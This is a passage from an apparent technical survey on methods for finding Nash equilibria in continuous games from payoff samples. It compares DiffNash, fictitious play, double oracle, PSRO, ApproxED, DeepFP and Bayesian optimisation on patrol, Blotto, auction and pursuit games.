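Two errors remain. First, the payoff $u(a_0)$ is an average over a sample of 128 rival actions, and noise in this average makes the exponential weight too high on average, by about 13% if the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of $\tau/2$. This favours actions with noisier payoffs, but does no harm if all payoffs are equally noisy. Second, the implementation rescales payoffs within each batch and limits the exponent to between $-3$ and 3, so the update follows the formula only approximately.

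### Reusing past actions

Because each new action takes 20 network calls, *DiffNash* stores and reuses the rival's 1,024 most recent actions. Older actions come from older strategies, so each needs a weight equal to its probability under the current strategy divided by its probability under the old one. Computing these probabilities exactly takes a lot of computation for a diffusion model, so the method instead estimates the difference between lower bounds on their logarithms, using one additional network call. This estimate is unbiased, but the bounds differ from the true log-probabilities, so the weights are approximate. The algorithm also caps the weights at 10.

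Reusing the rival's actions saved compute, cutting network calls by about 34% in a Cournot game with 30 markets, but made little difference to convergence. Reusing the player's own past actions mattered much more. The weighted loss can only strengthen actions that the current strategy still produces, so if the strategy narrows and stops producing a good action, it cannot recover it. When the strategy's spread falls below 10% of its initial value, the method replaces 3 of the 256 examples in each batch (about 1%) with the player's old actions. In a forest game with three guards, exploitability was 301 with this replay and 797 without it. Larger shares of old actions generally gave worse results.

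In experiments on the Cournot game, the multiplicative update converged much faster than fictitious play, which responds to the average of the rival's past strategies. With 30 markets, fictitious play made little progress in 600 iterations.

### Forest patrols

In the forest game, a defender places guards in a circular forest of radius 1, and an attacker chooses where each of its loggers stops. Each logger walks in a straight line from the edge to its stopping point. If its path passes within 0.1 of a guard, it is caught, which lowers the attacker's payoff by 4. Otherwise, it takes every tree within 0.04 of its stopping point. With five guards and five loggers, each player's action has ten coordinates.

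The first of the three competing methods is DeepFP, introduced by Nitin Kamra and colleagues in 2019. The second trains a single Gaussian with a multiplicative update like the one in *DiffNash*. The third, *DiffFP* (2025), also uses diffusion models, but it moves sampled actions along the payoff gradient and trains the model on the moved actions. The table shows estimated exploitability, measured in trees and averaged over five runs.

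| Forest | Guards and loggers | DeepFP | Single Gaussian | *DiffFP* | *DiffNash* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 each | 246 | 217 | 493 | 80 |
| F1 | 3 each | 373 | 315 | 741 | 122 |
| F2 | 1 each | 330 | 314 | 358 | 264 |
| F2 | 3 each | 687 | 500 | 822 | 301 |
| F3 | 5 each | 566 | 761 | 801 | 528 |
| F4 | 5 each | 777 | 1,141 | 823 | 623 |

In every row, *DiffNash* has the lowest average, but its 95% confidence interval overlaps that of the next-best method. Its advantage is largest in F1 and only 7% in F3. The reported 35.6% reduction compares its averages over all six games with those of DeepFP.

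*DiffFP* did worst in the first five rows, for a reason relevant to every method that uses payoff gradients. Moving a guard slightly usually doesn't change which loggers it catches, so the derivative of its payoff in a single run is zero. Its average payoff can still change with its position, because a few loggers at the edge of its reach escape or get caught. As in the first-price auction, the derivatives miss these jumps in payoff. *DiffFP*'s guards therefore got stuck, while a method that compares the payoffs of whole actions could still distinguish good positions from bad ones.

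### Blotto games

The Blotto experiments used six or ten battlefields and two kinds of payoff. In the symmetric version, a player's gain on a battlefield rises in proportion to its lead there, up to a lead of 1/16 of the budget. In the radial-band version, the researchers designed the payoffs so that the equilibrium lies in a narrow band of allocations, which runs from near the even split towards putting the whole budget on the first battlefield.

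| Battlefields | Payoffs | DeepFP | Single Gaussian | *DiffFP* | *DiffNash* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | symmetric | 6.85 | 6.81 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 10 | symmetric | 9.53 | 7.23 | 1.51 | 1.72 |
| 6 | radial band | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| 10 | radial band | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 0.53 |

In the symmetric games, *DiffFP* did slightly better than *DiffNash*, but the confidence intervals overlap. Payoff gradients are informative here because a player's payoff rises steadily as it adds resources to a battlefield where the two sides' allocations are close.

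In the symmetric games, DeepFP and the single Gaussian did worse than a player who does not randomise, so beating these two methods is weak evidence of a good strategy. If both players always split their budgets evenly across six battlefields, each can gain 2 by giving up two battlefields and winning the other four by the full margin. Exploitability is therefore 4, and it is also 4 with ten battlefields. The diffusion models were far from the optimum, since a specialised solver that uses the additive payoffs found a mixture of 42 allocations for six battlefields with almost zero exploitability on a grid.

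The headline 24.7% reduction is in average exploitability over the four games, relative to *DiffFP*. Compared with the best competing method in each game, the average reduction is about 8%, with exploitability 27% and 24% lower in the radial-band games but 3% and 14% higher in the symmetric ones.

*DiffNash* attributes *DiffFP*'s poor results in the radial-band games to missing gradients, as in the forest. The payoff formula does not support this, because a player's penalty outside the band grows with slope 15 as it moves away, so the gradient points back towards the band. The cause may instead be *DiffNash*'s own version of *DiffFP*, written because the original code was not available, or the way *DiffFP* uses the gradient.

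### Costs and limits

Each method in the forest and Blotto experiments got 40,000 gradient updates per player, but the methods used very different numbers of payoff queries. For each update, *DiffNash* evaluates 256 of its own actions against 128 rival actions, which takes 32,768 payoffs, or 1.3 billion per player over training. In the Blotto games, DeepFP trained on 400,000 plays. Computing 1.3 billion payoffs is feasible when each takes a fraction of a microsecond, but at one second each it would take 41 years. The comparison therefore does not show which method makes best use of a slow simulator.

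The final strategy also takes a lot of computation or storage to use, because it is the average over all 2,000 iterations. A player must either draw an iteration at random and run that iteration's 20-step model, or keep a large set of stored actions.

No experiment has compared a diffusion model with a mixture of several Gaussians. The comparison with a single Gaussian shows only that one component is too few. A mixture takes much less computation to sample, gives the probability of every action, and works in sequential games, whereas *DiffNash* covers only games in which both players act once. However, the one-shot mixture experiments used actions with at most three coordinates, and those with mixed equilibria used actions with only one. Nobody has tested whether a manageable number of components would be enough for actions with ten coordinates.

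Both methods rest on theory for two-player zero-sum games. *DiffNash* also did best on average over three runs per setting in a version of the forest game where guards and loggers value different trees. However, the multiplicative update is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in that version.

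## Building strategies from repeated best responses

A Gaussian mixture needs enough components before training starts. Another family of methods starts with one action per player and adds actions one at a time. The solver finds each player's best response to the current strategies, adds it to that player's set of actions, and mixes over the set.

The mixing matters because best responses alone can cycle. In the pursuit game, suppose both players start at 1. Player 1 jumps to $-1$, player 2 follows, player 1 jumps back to 1, player 2 follows again, and after four rounds both are where they started.

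### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. In the pursuit game, player 2's best response is the mean of player 1's past actions, and player 1's best response is the end of the interval farther from the mean of player 2's past actions. From the same start, player 2 plays $1, 1, 0, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac12$ and so on, while player 1 plays 1 once, $-1$ six times and then 1 again.

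The averages approach the equilibrium slowly. If $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the means of the past actions and $\overline{y^2}$ is the mean of player 2's squared actions, the exploitability of the average strategies is

$$2|\bar y|+\overline{y^2}+\bar x^2.$$

Player 2's average strategy always includes its first two plays, both at 1. After $n$ rounds, these two plays alone keep exploitability at $2/n$ or more, so getting it below 0.01 takes more than 200 rounds.

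Fictitious play converges in finite two-player zero-sum games and in finite potential games. In Lloyd Shapley's 1964 example, a non-zero-sum game with two players and three actions each, it cycles with ever longer runs of the same action. Little was known about its convergence in continuous zero-sum games when Adam, Horčík and colleagues reviewed the question in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020).

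When each response is a neural network, storing all of them takes a lot of memory. Neural fictitious self-play (Johannes Heinrich and David Silver, 2016), which needs only payoffs, instead keeps two networks per player. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning, and the other approximates the player's average strategy by learning to imitate the player's past behaviour.

Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, used it to train humanoid robots to box. Their robot has 29 degrees of freedom and tends to fall over when it explores motor commands freely. They first trained a controller to copy recorded human boxing, then compressed its movements into points on a sphere, and let two simulated robots compete with those points as their actions. The trained strategies also ran on physical robots. Yin and colleagues argue that the bounded action set makes the training consistent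 with convergence theory. The bound helps ensure that an equilibrium exists, but it does not ensure that training with approximate best responses and an imitated average will reach it.

### Double oracle on the pursuit game

Fictitious play gives every past response the same weight, however bad it has turned out to be. The double oracle method, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced for finite games in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a game. Each round has three steps:

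1. Solve the small game in which each player may use only the actions in its current set.
2. Find each player's best response to that solution among all its actions, and add it to the player's set.
3. Stop if the two best responses together gain at most $\varepsilon$.

The total gain in the last step is the exploitability of the small game's solution in the full game. Starting from the sets $\{1\}$ and $\{1\}$, the pursuit game goes as follows.

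| Round | Player 1's set | Player 2's set | Solution of the small game | Its value | Best responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ against $1$ | 0 | $-1$ and $1$ | 4 |
| 2 | $-1, 1$ | $1$ | $-1$ against $1$ | 4 | $-1$ and $-1$ | 4 |
| 3 | $-1, 1$ | $-1, 1$ | both mix equally | 2 | $\pm1$ and $0$ | 1 |
| 4 | $-1, 1$ | $-1, 0, 1$ | player 2 plays 0; player 1 has a choice | 1 | see below | 0 to 0.25 |

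In round 3, player 1 cannot get a payoff above 2, while player 2 can reduce that payoff from 2 to 1 by moving to 0. The value of the full game must therefore lie between 1 and 2, and every round gives a pair of bounds like this.

In round 4, suppose player 1 plays 1 with probability $p$. Player 2's expected loss is then $4p$ at $-1$, $4(1-p)$ at $1$, and 1 at 0. Any $p$ between 1/4 and 3/4 guarantees player 1 the value of 1 and is therefore optimal in the small game. With $p=1/2$, player 2's best response is 0, which it already plays, so the method stops at the exact equilibrium.

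With $p=1/4$, the mean of player 1's action is $-0.5$. Player 2 can respond with $-0.5$ and lose only 0.75, so the gap is 0.25 and the method continues. Adding $-0.5$ to player 2's set narrows the range to $3/8\le p\le3/4$. If the solver keeps returning the lower end, player 1's mean halves each round and the gap falls from 1/4 to 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256, without ever reaching zero. This is likely in practice because the simplex method for linear programs returns a corner of the set of solutions, which was 1/4 or 3/4 before $-0.5$ was added. An interior-point solver moves toward the middle of the set and would have found the equilibrium at once.

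The gap can also rise. If the solver returned $p=0.45$ in round 4, the gap would be 0.01. A solver with a stricter tolerance would add $-0.1$ and continue, but it could still return $p=0.75$ in the next small game, with a gap of 0.25. It is therefore better to keep the profile with the smallest gap so far than the last one.

When payoffs are exact, the method needs very few of them. If it searches for best responses on 201 evenly spaced actions, it needs the payoffs of all 201 against each action the opponent has used, which are two for player 1 and three for player 2. That makes 999 different payoffs out of the 40,401 in the full table. The extra rounds caused by a corner solution need no new payoffs.

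### What the convergence theorems assume

Adam and colleagues proved that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, the method stops after finitely many rounds in every two-player zero-sum game with compact action sets and continuous payoffs, and returns an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium that mixes finitely many actions. With $\varepsilon=0$ it may run forever in these games, but the limit of any convergent subsequence of its solutions is an equilibrium.

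The proof shows that no action can beat such a limit. An action that the solver added cannot beat it, because the action could not beat the solution of any small game that included it. By continuity, no limit of added actions can beat it either. Any other action did no better in each round than the best response the solver added, so it cannot beat the limit.

*Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (Kroupa and Votroubek, 2021) extended the theorem to any number of players and to games that are not zero-sum. Each player's own gain must then fall below $\varepsilon$. The small games become harder to solve, since a linear program no longer solves them. Kroupa and Votroubek used general-purpose solvers, which sometimes failed or looped indefinitely.

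Both theorems require an oracle that finds the best response over the whole action set. In the pursuit game, an oracle that searches only nearby actions stays at $(1,1)$ in round 1, so the measured gap is 0 instead of 4 and the method stops. If the oracle's response for each of two players earns at most $\delta$ less than the best response, the measured gap can understate exploitability by up to $2\delta$.

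In the experiments, the oracles often used the payoff formula. Adam and colleagues searched a uniform grid when the action was a single number, which needs only payoff queries, but for Colonel Blotto they solved an integer program built from the payoff function. Kroupa and Votroubek used global polynomial optimisation, which needs the polynomial's coefficients. In other cases they used a local solver, which happened to work well enough.

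With these oracles the method is fast on small problems. On 100 random five-player games with polynomial payoffs, it reached an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 after an average of 5.06 rounds and 0.78 seconds. On 100 network games, in which each player plays a game with a $20\times20$ payoff table against each neighbour, it took an average of 17.69 rounds and 0.29 seconds. The output of one three-player example has a typical flaw. Player 2 plays 0.35 about 71% of the time and 0.36 about 29%, although its payoff is a downward parabola in its own action, so its single best action lies between the two.

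Neither theorem bounds the number of rounds, and Adam and colleagues leave the speed as an open problem. A crude bound follows from a limit $L$ on the slope of the payoffs. While the gap of a two-player zero-sum game exceeds $\varepsilon$, at least one player gains more than $\varepsilon/2$ from its new action. That action must be farther than $\varepsilon/(2L)$ from every action in the player's set, because no action already in the set gains anything. With $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each player has room for at most 20 such actions in the unit interval and 64 million in a six-dimensional cube. In the worst case the method is no better than a grid, but it needs fewer payoff samples in games like the pursuit game, where a few actions are enough.

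The method converges slowly when payoffs are nearly discontinuous. In the Blotto game of Adam and colleagues, a player wins a battlefield outright only with a lead of at least $c$. A best response to an allocation adds $c$ on two battlefields and takes $2c$ from the third, so new actions move in steps of $c$. Convergence seemed to depend more on $c$ than on the number of battlefields. It was much faster when the players started with their whole budget on one battlefield than from a random allocation, because all later actions then stayed on a regular grid. Neither theorem covers auctions or classical Blotto, where any lead wins.

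### Training the best responses

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the exact oracle with a learning algorithm. Each "action" in the small game is a strategy, usually a neural network, trained against the current mixture of the opponent's networks. PSRO can use different rules to set the mixture's weights. Equal weights give fictitious play, the equilibrium of the small game gives double oracle, and all weight on the newest strategy gives self-play.

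*Evolution Strategies for Approximate Solution of Bayesian Games* (Li and Wellman, 2021) applies this scheme, using payoff queries alone, to symmetric auctions in which each bidder has several private values and submits several bids. Each strategy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, and evolution strategies train each new one. Martin and Sandholm object that double oracle for continuous actions produces strategies that do not generalise across observations. That objection does not apply here, because each network maps any set of values to bids.

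The experiments covered two auctions, each with 5, 10 or 15 bidders and an equal number of items. In the scheduling auction, a bidder needs a certain number of time slots and gets nothing from fewer. In the other, all items are identical and each additional one is worth less. The table shows the largest gain from deviating in the five-bidder auctions, for the final strategies of four methods and a strong hand-written strategy from earlier work.

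| Auction | Self-play | Fictitious play | Equilibrium of the small game | Pure strategy with minimised gain | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 19.1 | 3.47 | 2.51 | 3.51 | 5.30 |
| Identical items | 49.7 | 28.9 | 26.0 | 7.62 | 11.0 |

Self-play cycled and barely improved on its starting strategy. Solving the small game for the mixture weights did slightly better than weighting the strategies equally. In the second auction, both mixtures did badly relative to the average value of 64 that a bidder places on its first item, and a single well-tuned network did far better.

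That network came from a nested search. An inner run of evolution strategies trains a best response to a candidate strategy, and an outer run changes the candidate so that the best response gains less. The method recovered the known equilibria of first-, second- and third-price single-item auctions, but not those of all-pay auctions. It needs a lot of computation because every perturbed candidate in the outer run needs its own best response.

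The gains in the table are lower bounds because Li and Wellman tested each result only against the strategies that any method had produced in any run, about 600 networks. They used 5,000 simulations for each network, then measured the best ten again with 50,000 each, a total of 3.5 million simulations per result. Checking against the hand-written strategy alone would have been misleading, because in the identical-items auction it gained nothing against either mixture, while other networks in the pool gained more than 25.

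### Where the samples go

Training a best response and measuring the small game both use payoff runs. With five items, a network has 1,413 weights, and the rule Li and Wellman follow calls for 25 mirrored pairs of evaluations per gradient step. Each of these 50 evaluations averages 5,000 simulated auctions, so one step takes 250,000 runs.

With two players, estimating the payoff table takes few runs compared with finding the best responses. After 30 rounds the table has about 900 entries. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5, measuring each entry with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 runs, or 2.25 million in total, as many as nine gradient steps. Old entries stay valid, so each round only adds a row and a column. If every entry is accurate to within 0.01, neither player can gain more than 0.02 in the true small game by deviating from the solution of the measured game.

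Measuring every payoff takes many more runs when there are more players. With five bidders and 30 strategies, a bidder's four rivals can be divided among the strategies in 40,920 ways. Measuring the payoff of each of the bidder's 30 strategies against every division, with 500 runs per payoff, would take 614 million runs. Li and Wellman instead fitted a neural network to payoffs at 2,000 random divisions, which takes 30 million runs, the same number as 120 gradient steps. They draw a new data set for each small game. Fictitious play doesn't need these runs, so they consider it a reasonable choice despite its slightly worse results.

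Kubíček and colleagues also say that training best responses is the bottleneck, and that such methods typically need hundreds of them. This is consistent with the lower sample counts they report for their Gaussian mixture.

In games with several moves, PSRO draws one strategy at the start and plays it to the end. According to the survey in *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving*, the number of rounds PSRO needs can grow exponentially with the size of the game. A 2021 variant by Stephen McAleer and colleagues instead mixes at every decision, and the number of rounds it needs grows only linearly with the number of distinct situations a player can face. A later variant by the same group guarantees that exploitability never rises from one round to the next, which double oracle does not. Both guarantees are for two-player zero-sum games.

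### Sets that keep their size

*Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (Carlos Martin and Tuomas Sandholm, 2024) replaces the growing set with a fixed number $k$ of weighted actions per player. At every step, the solver adjusts the weights slightly to reduce exploitability in the small game, and at the same time shifts each action slightly to increase its payoff against the opponent's current mixture. It solves nothing exactly and does no global search.

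The solver ranks a player's $k$ actions by payoff, with the best at rank $k$, and multiplies the gradient of the action with rank $r$ by $r/k$. Actions with lower payoffs therefore move more slowly, which encourages them to specialise.

The pursuit game shows the effect. Player 1's actions start at 0.29 and 0.30 and player 2's at 0, the same start from which all the actions ended up at 1 before. With ranks, the action at 0.30 moves at full speed and the one at 0.29 at half speed. Player 2 chases their weighted average and overtakes the slower action, whose payoff now improves in the other direction. The slower action therefore turns around and moves toward $-1$, the second action that player 1 needs.

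In the published experiments, with 16 trials per setting, the method converged in the pursuit game whenever player 1 had at least two actions. It failed with one action per player, because it is then simultaneous gradient ascent. In games whose equilibrium spreads over an interval, such as the Glicksberg–Gross game, more actions gave lower exploitability. In one test, two players choose points on a circle, and player 1 wants to be far from player 2. This test is easier than it looks because playing any two opposite points equally often is an equilibrium, as is playing uniformly around the circle. The squared distance is $2-2\,x\cdot y$, so its expected value depends only on the averages of the two strategies.

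The method uses payoff gradients. Martin and Sandholm note that pseudo-gradients could replace them when payoffs jump, but their experiments smoothed the games instead. In their smoothed all-pay auction, for example, a bidder who bids 0.05 more than its rival gets 73% of the item instead of all of it. Smoothing a game this way requires access to its rules, as it does in the smoothed auctions of Kohring and colleagues.

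There is no general proof of convergence. In a two-player zero-sum game with fixed actions, the small game's exploitability is a convex function of the weights, so descending it with suitable step sizes leads to the small game's equilibrium. This argument no longer applies if the actions also change.

### Descending on exploitability

Best responses can also be used without building a small game, by adjusting the strategies directly to reduce exploitability. In *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019) train each player against an opponent that always plays a best response. They proved that in two-player zero-sum sequential games, the exploitability of the current strategies converges to zero, not only that of their average. In four benchmark games the method converged about as fast as standard algorithms.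 But it needs a new best response at every step, so it is practical only in games small enough to compute one.

Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, learn the best responses alongside the strategies. Let $x$ be the strategy profile and $y$ a list of candidate responses, one per player, and define

$$\phi(x,y)=\sum_i\big[u_i(y_i,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\big].$$

The largest value of $\phi$ over all $y$ is the exploitability of $x$, so the solver adjusts $x$ to lower $\phi$ and $y$ to raise it.

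Updating both the strategies and the responses by simple gradient steps fails. In the game $xy$, with strategies $x_1,x_2$ and responses $y_1,y_2$, the function is $\phi=y_1x_2-x_1y_2$, and the two sets of variables circle each other as the original players did. This happens because the best response jumps from one end of the interval $[-1,1]$ to the other whenever the opponent's strategy changes sign, and the gradient steps have to find it again each time. With exact best responses, $\phi$ becomes $|x_1|+|x_2|$, and descending it leads straight to the equilibrium.

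*ApproxED* offers two ways to keep the responses up to date. One trains a network that takes the whole strategy profile as input and outputs a response for each player, so it can store different responses to different strategies. The other keeps an ensemble of 10 candidates per player, uses the best one to update the strategies, and trains them all with the rank weights described above. Without these weights, one candidate sometimes dominated and the others never changed.

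Martin and Sandholm ran 64 trials per game, using a response network with one hidden layer of 32 units. Both versions converged fastest in the game $xy$, the Glicksberg–Gross game and small poker games. They also converged in Shapley's game and a three-player version of matching pennies, where all the gradient methods tested against them diverged.

Lowering exploitability does not remove the need to randomise. If each player in the pursuit game is limited to a single action, the descent still ends at an exploitability of 1. *ApproxED* therefore used strategy networks with a noise input for the Glicksberg–Gross game.

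The method assumes differentiable payoffs. When payoffs aren't differentiable, the suggested substitute for gradients is pseudo-gradients, which take additional simulator runs to estimate. The table shows how many payoff evaluations one update would need in a two-player game with exact payoffs, using one central difference along a random direction for each set of parameters.

| Method | Payoffs per update |
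|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient ascent | 4 |
| Fixed sets of $k$ actions, each tested against all the opponent's | $5k^2$ |
| *ApproxED* with a response network | 10 |
| *ApproxED* with ensembles of 10 | 46 |

If each of the two strategies is a network with 141 weights, the response network has 282 inputs and 282 outputs, which comes to 18,362 weights with one hidden layer of 32 units. A single random direction gives a very poor gradient estimate for so many weights, so the response network would need far more runs per update than the four listed in the table. The ensemble avoids this problem because each candidate has only the 141 weights of an ordinary strategy, and the solver can run the candidates in parallel.

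## Learning a model of the payoffs

The payoff of a given pair of actions stays the same when the strategies change, whereas a gradient estimate becomes outdated. A solver can therefore keep all the payoffs it has sampled, fit a function to them, and search for an equilibrium of the fitted game without further queries. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh did this with ordinary regression in 2007.

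In the Cournot game, each firm's payoff is a quadratic function of two quantities, which has six coefficients. Every run returns both firms' payoffs, so six exact runs at well-chosen profiles determine both functions, and the equilibrium follows by algebra. Central differences took 32 runs to get within a mean squared distance of 0.01 of the equilibrium. With exact gradients, three queries would be enough, because each firm's slope has only three coefficients. These low counts depend on knowing that the payoffs are quadratic, whereas a general-purpose model has to learn the shape as well.

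### DeepFP step by step

Kamra, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *DeepFP for Finding Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Action Spaces*, combine fictitious play with a neural network that predicts payoffs. Each player also has a generator, which is a randomised policy network like those described earlier. One round goes as follows:

1. Each player draws an action from its generator.
2. The solver runs the game once with these actions and stores the actions and payoffs.
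3. It draws a batch of stored plays and adjusts the payoff network to reduce the squared error of its predictions.
4. For each player, it draws some of the opponent's stored actions, generates fresh actions of the player's own, and moves the generator's weights in the direction that raises the predicted payoff.

The last step uses the derivative of the payoff network, so it needs no perturbations or new runs. In the Cournot game, suppose firm 1 produces 2 and the store contains rival quantities of 1.5 and 2.5. A perfect payoff network would give slopes of 3.5 and 2.5, which average 3.

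Each generator learns a response to the opponent's past play, and DeepFP returns its store of past actions as the strategy. Convergence theory for this kind of fictitious play requires the responses to eventually become exact, and Kamra and colleagues acknowledge that their generators' responses may not.

Their first tests used a Cournot game in which both firms produce 1/3 at equilibrium and a zero-sum game with a pure equilibrium at $(1/3, 5/6)$. The learned strategies approached the equilibrium in both. However, these tests used the exact payoff formula in place of the payoff network, so they did not test how well the method learns a model.

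### Forest patrols with a learned model

The forest game used a learned payoff network only to train the attacker. The defender's gradient is close to zero almost everywhere, the same problem that left the guards in *DiffFP* stuck, so Kamra and colleagues gave the defender a hand-designed search. The search takes three stored attacks, works out where a guard would have to stand to catch each logger, and places the guards greedily where these areas overlap. This requires the geometry of the forest, which a simulator that returns only payoffs does not provide.

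With one guard and one logger, DeepFP was compared with a grid of 1,440 positions per player. Filling in the grid's payoff table took 20 runs per entry, about 41 million in total. DeepFP played 40,000 games, with up to three more payoff queries per game for the defender's search, so it used about 260 times fewer runs. The grid generally gave the defender the better strategy, although DeepFP did better in one forest. With two guards and two loggers, the table would have $4\times10^{12}$ entries, so DeepFP was compared only with OptGradFP, an older gradient method.

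The measure of quality was the most an attacker could earn against the learned patrol. This amount is not zero at equilibrium, because even the best patrol loses some trees.

| Forest | Guards and loggers | DeepFP | OptGradFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2 each | 153 | 213 |
| F3 | 2 each | 135 | 187 |
| F3 | 3 each | 138 | 190 |
| F4 | 2 each | 54 | 49 |

DeepFP took 0.64 hours to train on average, compared with 23 hours for OptGradFP. OptGradFP replays old games in the simulator, while DeepFP uses its payoff network instead. Checking a finished patrol took 150,000 to 300,000 simulator runs, about as many as training did.

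The evidence on how DeepFP handles larger games is mixed. *DiffNash* cites Kamra and colleagues as reporting worse performance in high dimensions, but the two F3 results barely differ, and Kamra and colleagues conclude that DeepFP scales well. Performance does decline when *DiffNash* reruns DeepFP. In one forest, the attacker's best reward against DeepFP's patrol rose from 339 with one guard and one logger to 702 with three of each, while against the diffusion model's patrol it rose only from 301 to 323.

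Kamra and colleagues also found a failure unrelated to size. In a forest with three dense patches of trees and almost nothing between them, one guard and one logger got stuck on a single patch because the payoff gradient between patches is zero. With three guards and three loggers, the players mostly escaped, which Kamra and colleagues attribute to the defender's search, since it does not follow gradients.

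### Whether generators need a model

Martin and Sandholm replied that generators do not need a payoff network, since their own learned from payoff values alone. Training without one took many more runs, 200 million per player compared with DeepFP's 40,000 games. This ratio of several thousand is only a rough guide to the difference, because the games differ and Martin and Sandholm used a tiny learning rate. The advantage of their approach is that errors in the gradient estimates average out over many steps, whereas an error in a fitted payoff function biases every update in the same direction until new data corrects it.

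### Gaussian processes

If each run takes minutes or hours, even 40,000 are too many. Methods for this case usually fit a Gaussian process, which predicts the payoff at any profile and also gives a standard deviation for the prediction. It treats the payoffs at any set of profiles as jointly Gaussian, with a correlation that falls with distance. A kernel function $k(x,x')$ specifies this covariance. After runs at $n$ profiles with payoffs $f$, the prediction at a new profile $x$ has mean and variance

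$$\mu(x)=k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}f,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}k(x),$$

where $k(x)$ lists the covariances between $x$ and the profiles already run, and $K$ contains the covariances among those profiles, with the noise variance added on the diagonal.

Suppose the kernel is $e^{-r^2/2}$ for profiles a distance $r$ apart, and one exact run returned a payoff 1 above average. At a distance of 0.5 from that run, the model predicts a payoff 0.88 above average, with a standard deviation of 0.47. At a distance of 2, it predicts 0.14 above average with a standard deviation of 0.99, almost the same as with no run. The solver fits one such model per player, and each model takes the actions of all players as input.

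### Choosing the next profile

The solver first runs profiles spread over the whole space and fits the models to the results. It then repeatedly uses the models to pick the next profile, runs it, and refits. This procedure is called Bayesian optimisation. With a single player, the solver picks a profile that might have a high payoff. In a game the goal is an equilibrium rather than a high payoff, so the selection rule has to change.

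*A Bayesian optimization approach to find Nash equilibria* (Picheny, Binois and Habbal, 2016) restricts the players to a grid and proposes two rules for choosing the next profile to simulate. The first picks the profile most likely to be an equilibrium. If firm 1's quantity is its best reply with probability 0.6 and firm 2's with probability 0.5, the profile scores 0.3. The second draws 20 random sets of payoff functions that fit the data, finds the equilibrium of each, and picks the profile expected to reduce the spread of these equilibria the most. Scoring one candidate under the second rule takes 400 equilibrium searches, but these use the models, not the simulator.

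Al-Dujaili, Hemberg and O'Reilly (2018), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria for Black-Box Games*, do without the grid. They pick the profile where the models predict the smallest gain from deviating, and in 5% of rounds the profile where the models are least certain. Finding each player's best response for every candidate would be slow, so they approximate its payoff by

$$\bar\mu_i+2.33\,\bar\sigma_i,$$

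the mean and standard deviation of the predicted payoffs over all of player $i$'s actions. In the pursuit game with player 2 at 0, this gives 1.03 for player 1, whose best payoff is 1. For player 2 it is much worse. When player 1 is at 1, it gives 1.44, although player 2 can never earn more than 0. Such errors can move the solution. Even with a perfect model of the Cournot game, the predicted gain, which the implementation divides by $\bar\sigma_i$, is smallest near $(2.9,2.9)$ and not at $(3,3)$. Exploitability there is about 0.04.

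The table compares the simulator runs in the experiments. As the alternative, Picheny and colleagues tested a fixed-point method, which repeatedly moves each player partway to its best response and estimates gradients by finite differences.

| Source | Players | Coordinates, all players | Runs with a model | Runs of the fixed-point method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picheny and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 8–14 | 200–1,000 |
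| Picheny and colleagues | 4 | 8 | 81–95 | 3,000–5,000 |
| Picheny and colleagues | 4 | 16 | 196–232 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Picheny and colleagues, noisy costs | 2 | 16 | 1,000 | about 5,000 without noise |
| Al-Dujaili and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 40 | not tested |
| Al-Dujaili and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 120 | not tested |

In the first game, the fixed-point method also failed in two of five attempts, stopping at a point that is not an equilibrium. With noisy costs, the model-based search quickly found the right region but did not settle on one profile.

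These are impressive numbers, but the test games are easy. In the four-player game, each player steers a moving point towards its own target, and its cost is quadratic in all the coordinates. A quadratic function has 45 coefficients in eight dimensions and 153 in sixteen, so plain regression would recover the costs exactly with fewer runs than the Gaussian process used. Of the 81 to 95 runs in eight dimensions, 80 were the starting set. Three of the four test games of Al-Dujaili and colleagues have the payoff

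$$u_1=(x_2-x_2^*)^2-(x_1-x_1^*)^2,\qquad u_2=-u_1,$$

in which each player's best action is the same whatever the other does. Solving them takes two separate optimisations and no reasoning about the opponent.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues also compared their method, which uses no grid, with the grid version. The grid version did better when the grid contained the equilibrium and payoffs were exact, and in general for budgets of up to 25 runs. With noise, or with the equilibrium off the grid, their method reached lower regret.

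### What is proved

*No-regret Sample-efficient Bayesian Optimization for Finding Nash Equilibria with Unknown Utilities* (Tay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gave the first method of this kind with a no-regret guarantee for pure equilibria. Earlier methods were not known to converge. The proof uses confidence bounds. With high probability, every payoff lies within a few standard deviations of its prediction. A player's gain from deviating is therefore at most the highest plausible payoff of any deviation minus the lowest plausible payoff of the current action. Suppose the models predict 10 for the current action with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10.1 for the best deviation with a standard deviation of 0.3. With bounds of two standard deviations, the gain is at most $10.7-9.8=0.9$, and a run at the deviation would tighten this bound.

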